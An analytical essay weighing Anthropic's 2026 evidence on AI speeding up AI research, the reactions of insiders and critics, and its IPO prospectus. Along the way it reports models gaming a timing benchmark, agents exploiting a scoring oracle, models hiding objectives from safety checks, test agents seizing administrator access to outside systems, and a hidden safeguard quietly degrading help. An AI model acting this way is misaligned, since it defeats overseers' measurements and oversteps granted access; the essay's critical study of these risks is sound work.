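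"When AI builds itself" described choosing goals as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. Evidence about choosing goals therefore matters more here than evidence about reaching them, but the essay has much less of it.

Some of the essay's evidence comes from public benchmarks, whose scores anyone can check. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, scores rose from low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published study from its code and data, they rose from about 20% to nearly the maximum in fifteen months. The essay relies on Anthropic's own records and experiments for AI's effect on AI development itself, which public benchmarks can't measure.

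### Claude's share of the code

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines that went into production and that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining code.

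No outsider can inspect the codebase, but the number is plausible. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. The bigger problem is that lines of code are a poor measure of who makes the decisions. An engineer who tells Claude what to build and then reviews the result may have made every important decision without writing any code.

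Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code as before. The essay's introduction uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, while the body uses 2024. The discrepancy makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat until 2025, but it is a careless way to present the essay's first internal figure. Favaro and Clark say the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. Kwa's central estimate of the gain was about 2.5x.

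The third figure Anthropic reports is about whether the code works. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. In one example, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the one debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic thought a person would have needed two to three days.

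Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, marking one as successful if Claude had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. The essay does not report how often human graders agreed with this judge. Engineers who trust Claude more will also check its work less and so correct it less. This could explain some of the rise from 26% to 76%, although probably not most of it. Anthropic could test this by having engineers re-examine a random sample of the sessions marked successful.

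### The 52-fold speed-up

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Favaro and Clark conclude that in this part of research Claude has gone "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year".

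According to a footnote, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is looser because it gives the time a person needs to reach 4x, but not how far a person would get in a month. Tom's Hardware points to an older METR benchmark on which AI agents beat human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours each. Today's agents are far stronger, but the result shows why a few hours of human work is a low bar.

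The Anthropic system card from which the 52x comes also has results from similar tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of training code (used in the essay) | 16.5x | 34x | 51.9x |
| Speed-up of a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip | 252x | 190x | 399x |
| Error in forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
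| Score on a task with a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Complex tests passed by a new compiler | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Mythos Preview did best on all five tests, so its improvement doesn't depend on which test is chosen. But Opus 4.6 was slightly or substantially worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the five, and the essay used the test with the steepest and smoothest rise. Opus 4.6 also reached 427x on the kernel test when Anthropic ran it with different software, which is higher than Mythos Preview's score with the standard software, so the results depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself.

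Mythos Preview also found a new way to cheat on the test that the essay features. It moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, which then only had to look up the answer. Anthropic says it excluded the invalid attempts and had people check the best scores by hand, so the 52x figure is probably valid. The essay doesn't mention the cheating, although a system that games its own measurements would be a serious problem for anyone who let it build its successor. It also doesn't mention that Anthropic had stopped using these tests to decide whether a model was dangerous, because recent models did too well on them.

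### Nine agents and two researchers

The experiment closest to real research is by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They worked on a safety problem that will matter if AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it: how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

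(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% recovers 23% of the 20-point gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and the best method recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent a combined 800 hours over five days inventing and testing their own methods. The best of these recovered 97%, and the run cost about $18,000.

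The contest was less even than the two percentages suggest. The two researchers tuned old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some abused this by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks.

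Favaro and Clark write, accurately, that setting the direction was the only meaningful thing a person did, but it helped the agents a great deal. The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different line of research to start from. When they didn't, the agents crowded into a few similar ideas, progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. This is some of the best evidence in the whole case about choosing what to work on, and it suggests that in early 2026 the agents still needed people to make that choice.

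The essay discloses that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". Wen and colleagues report more bluntly that one of the agents' methods gained half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. That method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, so it was not the one that scored 97%, although an Anthropic summary described it as the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly to Sonnet 4. The 97% method did work on new sets of mathematics and coding questions.

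Outsiders can check this experiment better than anything else Anthropic did for the essay, because the code and data are public and the models are small and freely available. It also held up fairly well in an August 2026 follow-up, in which Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct bad behaviour in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This largely answers the objection that the agents' methods work only on toy models, although people still chose the problem and how to score it.

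### The test of research judgement

Favaro and Clark also tried to measure judgement directly. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in a direction that was unproductive for a while. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

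The chart compares models on the question "Can the model pick a better next step than the human?" Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did so 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Readers cannot answer that question from these percentages, because Anthropic chose moments where the human had gone wrong. A chess beginner would often improve on a grandmaster's move if tested only on positions where the grandmaster had blundered. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that this is not a like-for-like comparison. They use the human's choice as a fixed yardstick for comparing models, which is reasonable because every model faced the same 129 moments. With so few moments, chance could move either result by eight or nine points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

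According to a footnote, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This was meant to check whether the judge simply preferred anything a Claude model wrote, in which case the models would have won often in both sets. The 20% result rules out an overwhelming bias, but the judge could still have a mild preference for text written by models like itself.

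Together, the two results allow a rough estimate that the essay doesn't make. If researchers are off course at a fraction d of all moments and choose well at the rest, the model would have the better idea this often:

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

| Share of moments at which the researcher is off course | How often the model's idea is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

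For Mythos Preview to beat its human colleagues more than half the time, they would have to be heading the wrong way at over two thirds of their decisions, which seems unlikely of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate is crude, because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong choices and the footnote gives one rounded figure for all the models. It may also be unfair to Claude, because a model that proposes exactly what a good researcher did has matched the researcher without beating them. The judge also knew that the researcher's strong choices had worked, whereas nobody had tried the model's alternatives.

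Even so, a reader who sees only the 64% will probably conclude that Claude has overtaken researchers at deciding what to do next. Seeing the 20% as well would prevent that. Anthropic deserves credit for running the second test and publishing the result, but it should have put the two numbers side by side.

A model that is good at noticing when a researcher is making a mistake is useful even if some of its suggestions are bad, because the researcher can ignore those. A system that builds its successor alone has no one to reject its bad choices, so how often it makes them matters much more. The test also covered only the next step in a problem someone had already chosen. Deciding which problems are worth months of effort is harder, and the essay does not measure how well models do it.

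### From the evidence to the forecast

Favaro and Clark expect the objection that choosing which problems to work on matters most. They reply that great new ideas in AI are years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, they write, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration".

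The evidence supports acceleration but not "compounding", which would require each model to make the next improvement come faster than the last. None of the essay's internal measurements tests that. If people keep choosing the direction, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup, however fast Claude does the rest. Favaro and Clark cite the law later in the essay and add that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

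Anthropic had published evidence closer to that question eight weeks earlier. The Mythos Preview system card credits human research for the model's unusually large gains. It also describes how Anthropic followed up several early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The essay takes its 52x figure from the same part of the system card but leaves out these findings.

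They would not have refuted the forecast. Anthropic noted in April that the gains in Mythos Preview reflect help from earlier and weaker models, and that Mythos Preview's own effect on later models was not yet visible. But they would have mattered more than the number of lines of code to a reader trying to judge how close AI is to improving itself.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the forecast could fail if the trend flattens, if more data and computing power do not produce good judgement, or if chips or electricity run short. They include this possibility "for completeness" but think it unlikely, because every ability they can measure has followed the same rising curve without yet levelling off. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because growth looks much the same before it levels off as it does when it is going to continue.

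### Three days after the filing

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator, which gave it the option of selling shares to the public. It published the essay three days later. A TheStreet article in the Miami Herald described the timing as part of a pattern, since Anthropic had also expanded access to its most powerful model the day after filing.

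Anthropic controlled both dates, so it must at least have accepted how they would look together. But it had given the same warning before the filing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the Anthropic Institute published a research agenda on 7 May that reported early signs of AI speeding up AI development. In the same week, Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The essay also uses figures from May, so it could not have come out much earlier in the same form.

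This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the warning for the share sale. The sale could still have influenced how Anthropic presented the warning, because companies prepare a prospectus for months and the May agenda probably falls within that period. The essay's contents are better evidence of its purpose than its date is.

### Critics and headlines

The most common objection was that Anthropic had presented a better tool as something more. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that more AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful and not "a great leap". Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, called the essay something of a "bait and switch" because it warned of losing control but showed only faster coding under human control. Techzine argued that people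 had invented most of the recent advances in how AI systems work and would continue to do so.

This is a fair description of the code figures. It fits the nine agents less well, since they proposed their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments, which is more than faster coding. Marcus's charge also depends on readers missing the essay's opening paragraphs, where Favaro and Clark write that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Marcus agreed that their argument for slowing down deserved consideration.

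Tom's Hardware objected that every figure behind the warning came from inside Anthropic and was unaudited. That is true of the code share, the 76% and the judgement test, but the benchmarks and the code for the agents are public. Tom's Hardware was also right that the essay doesn't break down how much recent progress came from AI and how much from human research, data and computing power. Its complaint that Anthropic "half-buries" the importance of computing power is unfair. The essay's second paragraph makes the forecast conditional on having enough computing power, and in the scenario of full self-improvement, progress depends entirely on it.

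Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". He was questioning their motives and made no claim about the evidence, so the essay's text can't confirm or refute his accusation. Anthropic did not respond when Scientific American asked about the criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do.

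The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made the opposite criticism, that Anthropic was right to issue a warning but had understated the risks. Its article took the essay as clear proof that progress towards recursive self-improvement was astonishingly fast.

Many people probably saw only the headlines, which were often stronger than the essay. Favaro and Clark wrote that AI "could" become able to build its successors. CP24 ran a CNN report under the headline *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* (2026), although the summary underneath used "may". Outlook Business went further and reported in its headline that Anthropic says AI can build itself.

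The same thing happened to the passage about a pause. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option to pause, and expected Anthropic to take part if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Fortune reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause". Nusca (2026) wrote more accurately in Fortune's newsletter that Anthropic had asked its peers to consider slowing down. Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". He was probably questioning Anthropic's sincerity, but the essay does not call for an immediate slowdown.

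Anthropic did not write the headlines, but it did choose the title "When AI builds itself", and "when" assumes what the text leaves open.

### Argument and advertisement

Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay. In *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, The Economist asked what market leader would not want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but it also thought Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere. The essay contains both marketing and sincere belief, in different parts of the text.

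The parts of the essay that read as argument give a method and a reason to doubt the result. They include the warning about lines of code, the admission that the agents' work did not transfer cleanly, and the footnote with the 20%, which would serve no purpose in an advertisement. The essay contains a good deal of technical detail, although Newport has called recursive self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" for avoiding such detail. Critics took many of their best points from the essay itself.

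Other parts would suit a sales brochure. Favaro and Clark state that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, and imagine that figure growing to 10,000 or 100,000. They offer no data for these numbers, which would appeal to an employer considering a subscription. They also report that Claude made more than 800 fixes, which the engineer overseeing it estimated would have taken a person four years. Quotations from staff, mostly enthusiastic but a few melancholy, appear between the findings. Favaro and Clark first write that staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but that many believe it now matches human work. They then state as fact that it does, without mentioning the disagreement.

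Five days after the essay, Anthropic acted on its stated concern by releasing Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model less helpful on requests it identified as frontier AI development. The company lost some goodwill as a result. The Daily AI Digest's *Anthropic Backtracks On Silent Sabotage Strategy* (2026) reported two days later that Anthropic had retreated and would let users see when the safeguard was active. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records the revision on the same day. A company that feared self-improving AI would have reason to limit its model's help with frontier AI development, but so would a company that wanted to slow its rivals. Anthropic would have had to restrict its own research as well to show that fear was the reason.

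## Researchers who resigned, and outsiders who agree or disagree

If the labs' warnings were only marketing, we wouldn't expect people who gain nothing from them to repeat them. Anthropic published the June essay, so we can't use it to test this prediction. Statements by people who have left the labs, or never worked for one, are a better test.

### What the Anthropic researchers said

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also said that many executives and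 senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, confirmed that staff really believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less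 responsible competitors.

Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", according to Nairobi Law Monthly. He was worried that AI might soon improve itself until it threatened humanity. His 10% therefore depends on a forecast about RSI. Staff can confirm that their colleagues share this forecast, but confirming this doesn't make the forecast any more likely to be right. Coxon's thread contains no measurement of how close RSI is.

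Hubinger had told his colleagues much the same thing a year earlier. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he published under the username evhub (2025), is a version of a document he had written for Anthropic's staff. He considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. He wrote the original for colleagues rather than customers, so it is good evidence that he means what he says.

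An OpenAI researcher argued in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests reveal less and less about how they would behave unobserved. The researcher also conceded that today's models need far more data than people do and learn only superficially after training. OpenAI would be unlikely to choose either point for its marketing.

### What Coxon gave up

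Anthropic's employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there for six months. Coxon left after four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The value of the shares he gave up is not public, but Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Most researchers who had resigned from other labs over safety had worked there for years and presumably already owned their shares.

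Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, so he could profit from his own warning if talk of self-improving AI raises the value of every lab. But he also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, which would badly hurt OpenAI's share price. On balance, his resignation seems to be evidence that he believes the warning, because someone who didn't would have done better to wait two months before resigning.

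Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His accusation of irresponsibility is therefore narrower than it first sounds. The admission also makes him more credible, since someone who only wanted to damage the company would have left it out.

Hubinger's and Marks's shareholdings are harder to interpret. Long-serving employees of a company about to go public usually own a lot of its stock, so they would gain from anything that raised its value, but it is not obvious that their posts did. After reading them, a potential investor might admire a company whose technology is so powerful, or might worry that the government will shut it down. Hall's Scientific American article, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, called Hubinger's post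 "a move no public relations team would have signed off on".

### How sincere staff can still help the company

By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo's calculation in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon told readers that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight", and that Anthropic understood the danger better than OpenAI did, which is close to what Anthropic says about itself.

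Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. A company that markets itself as taking the danger seriously can withstand this kind of accusation more easily than its rivals could. Tolerating such posts may also help it keep its researchers. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical list of risk factors for the labs' share offerings, includes the risk that employees will leave if the company stops them from frightening everyone on social media.

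All of this could have happened without anyone planning it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, believes Coxon acted in good faith. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups to spread the posts. But Lambert thinks nobody involved expected the posts to reach so many people.

The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), suggested a stricter test of what Anthropic believes. He wrote that if the company was intellectually honest, the risk of extinction had better appear in its prospectus. Employees can post what they like in a personal capacity, but a company can be sued over what its prospectus says or leaves out.

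### Twenty-five anonymous interviews

A year before Coxon resigned, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees were anonymous, so they had little to gain from publicity. Seven worked at leading labs and four used to. Nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

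Field and colleagues had invited 182 people. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at AI conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. To avoid hearing only from people who agreed with one another, Field and colleagues asked participants to suggest researchers who might disagree with them.

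Twenty of the 25 participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 had such doubts and still considered automated research a severe risk. Most of those who worried about automated research thought it would make every other AI risk arrive faster, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

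Participants' answers varied by employer. Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research through step-by-step improvement. University researchers more often expected fundamental obstacles, and most of the participants who showed little concern were academics. The four former lab employees had mixed views.

Field and colleagues attribute much of this split to workplace culture. Everyone they interviewed at a lab regularly discussed these scenarios with colleagues, with encouragement from leadership. A PhD student said that an academic who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought that academics feared losing their funding. Sceptical participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

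The study is better at explaining why researchers disagree than at showing how many hold each view. People who agreed to spend an hour discussing automated AI research probably find it more important than the 157 who were invited and didn't take part. One author developed the themes, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The comparison between labs and universities is based on seven people from labs and nine from universities, so one or two different answers would noticeably change it.

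### Larger surveys

AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine-learning researchers, has asked far more people. Nolan reports that in its 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

These two answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them combined. The difference suggests that many researchers have no settled estimate and that the question's wording strongly affects their answers. Nolan notes that 10% is close to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger was talking about the next ten years and the survey question had no deadline, so Hubinger's view is considerably more alarming.

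The 2023 edition, "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", had 2,778 respondents and included a question about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Most of those who answered thought there was at least a roughly even chance that this argument was broadly correct.

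Few of these researchers can have worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, which were much smaller then, so their answers suggest that people outside the labs also take an intelligence explosion seriously. But the majority includes everyone who answered "about even", and the argument assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. A person could accept the argument and still think AI was 50 years from doing that. The respondents also had not yet seen AI agents carry out research tasks when they were surveyed.

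### Critics who accept the danger

In November 2026 a group of well-known people signed a statement condemning Anthropic, particularly its pursuit of RSI. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists as signatories the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, as well as Nobel laureates, Fields medallists and co-founders of the AI companies xAI and Hugging Face. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, says that RSI will rapidly create systems people cannot control. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors that RSI is its competitive advantage.

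The institute supports this by pointing to Anthropic's conduct in 2023. That year the company warned publicly that using advanced AI in AI research could make catastrophic risks arrive sooner, while a leaked presentation showed it pitching investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The institute also quotes Hubinger's 10% as evidence against his employer.

The institute repeats the warning in order to hurt the company, which counts against the theory that the warnings are only marketing. This fits a milder version of the theory, in which Anthropic believes in the danger and also profits from warning about it. The institute has its own interests, since it depends on donors who share its fears, and a co-founder of xAI may not be a neutral judge of Anthropic.

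The signatures are weaker evidence about RSI than the campaign's headline suggests. The sentence the institute quotes from the statement calls for curbs on Anthropic's "political influence" and rejects its "bid for technological dominance". People can agree with that because they distrust powerful companies. Pinker dismissed fears of runaway AI in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says most experts believe that people would lose control of AI systems that improve themselves autonomously, a stronger claim than the interviews or surveys above support.

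Some outsiders have changed their minds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that AI could not want to kill anyone because it has no wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), Gowers described that as the kind of argument people make before they have read the replies to it. He now says he is too uncertain to recommend any position. He advises a safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research immediately after winning a Fields Medal, partly because he feared extinction and partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Neither man depended on a lab's share price rising, but Gowers stresses that he is no expert on AI, and his doubts are about extinction in general, not when RSI will arrive.

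Expert outsiders are harder to find, because many of the best-informed people have worked for a lab or later join one. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) lists Paul Christiano, a former US government AI safety official, among Coxon's supporters. He had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, and *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) notes that he had joined its board by November. Speaking for himself, he saw a one in three chance that within a year, if nothing slows progress, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

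### Sceptics and their interests

Sceptics with nothing to sell have made different arguments. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, because an AI would have its own reasons to avoid it. He says this is true even if AIs don't really have wants, as long as they act as if they do. If he is right, the risk of an AI secretly upgrading itself is smaller. But labs are automating AI research by assigning it to their models, so recursive self-improvement could start without any model choosing it.

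In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) says he is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another than about AI killing everyone. That ranking is reasonable, but his argument is about extinction, and recursive self-improvement could make human misuse worse too.

Lambert considers RSI a way of using more computing power to find a good recipe for a model, and expects much lower returns than people at the labs do. He thinks they underrate how much human decisions slow down a large organisation, and he expects AI to remain weak at intuition and creativity even as it becomes superhuman in other fields. He also points out that efficiency gains have not yet made models drastically smaller and cheaper. This objection is useful because later evidence could prove it wrong. Lambert says that he supports open models, which anyone can download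 and run, and that he fears an attack using one would lead to severe restrictions. Public alarm would make those restrictions more likely, so he has something to lose if people believe Coxon.

The security experts whom Hall interviewed have an interest too. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits, which sells security services, said the break-ins by AI agents during the summer had generally been security incidents, and that better security might be the more attainable place to start. But he declined to predict the future, and someone can agree with him about the break-ins and still share Hubinger's fears about later models.

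Jensen Huang has much more at stake. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that most labs use, and would lose orders if governments slowed AI development. He said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. In September 2026 he was among the industry leaders who invoked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A chip company would benefit most if AI were extraordinarily capable but only modestly dangerous. Yann LeCun's reassurances involve a similar conflict of interest, since his AI company competes with the labs for investors. Both men could still be right, but their statements deserve about as much skepticism as Anthropic's warnings.

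### What agreement among insiders cannot prove

The prediction at the start of this section is wrong. Anonymous researchers, academics and Anthropic's fiercest critics all treat automated AI research as dangerous, and one researcher gave up valuable shares to say so. The labs' warnings are therefore more than marketing. But the agreement of hundreds of lab employees that RSI is close is much weaker evidence than it seems, because people who believe this are more likely to choose to work at the labs.

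An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect an intelligence explosion soon and 800 do not. Those who expect one are keener to work at a lab, so 30% of them join one, compared with 5% of the rest:

| | Join a lab | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expect an explosion soon | 60 | 140 |
| Do not expect one | 40 | 760 |
| Share who expect one | 60% | 16% |

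A solid majority of people at the labs would be believers, compared with a small minority in the rest of the field, even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind. The percentages would be the same whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming. Participants in the interview study described this kind of selection, saying that "deep believers" leave universities for the labs.

Marks's remark about seniority is ambiguous in the same way. Senior staff may worry more because they see more of the evidence. They may also have joined early, when only people who strongly believed in rapid progress would have taken the job, and those who believed it most may have been the most likely to stay.

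Insiders can reasonably reply that they have watched the progress at first hand. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember the objections of two and four years ago and saw them proved wrong. Lambert accepts that many of these researchers have repeatedly been right about AI, but says this does not make their next forecast right. They have mostly been right that more computing power and data would produce more capable models. RSI also requires that AI can take over the choice of what to research. On that question, insiders share the same few internal results and talk mainly to one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

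A better survey could show whether lab employees believe the warnings because labs attract believers or because of evidence they see inside. Labs could ask new employees for their forecasts on the day they arrive and again a year later. If people who joined as doubters regularly became believers, and still believed after leaving and selling their shares, the evidence inside would probably be persuasive. The interview study included only four former employees, which is too few to tell, and their views were mixed.

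## What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

Azeem Azhar's test of Anthropic's honesty was whether its prospectus would mention the risk of extinction. The company had to file the prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft in June, and the prospectus it made public on 26 October mentioned the risk.

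About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length proves little, because the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words and did not warn that its product might end humanity. Most of the risks Anthropic lists are ordinary ones, such as competition, regulation and debt. 虎嗅网 (2026), in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*, counted nine risk factors on safety, six of them about AI itself.

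### How the prospectus describes the danger

Anthropic told investors that "concerns have been raised" that "sufficiently advanced" AI systems without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The wording is guarded. It attributes the concerns to people inside Anthropic as well as outside researchers, regulators and policymakers, and it gives no probability. It also doesn't mention that Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

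The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also noticed the passive voice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down the danger "quite a lot". The prospectus's wording on extinction supports his conclusion.

Some passages in the prospectus count against Mowshowitz's further view that Anthropic mostly treated alignment as a routine matter. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal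 information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI accident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry.

### Self-improvement as a business plan

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's June essay had used "Closing the loop" as the heading for a future stage, dated "20XX?", in which agents might build and train models themselves, and had warned that full RSI might increase the risk of people losing control. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic was pitching investors on the same development it had described to the public as a danger. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute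 made much the same accusation in November.

The passages that journalists quoted support much of this reading. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Nolan reports that it also said its models produce "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic therefore depends on using its models to build better ones.

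But those passages describe AI doing more of the work, not all of it. Anthropic addressed full RSI in an amendment on 2 November. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive models without meaningful human supervision, even if that became technically possible. Anthropic was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control.

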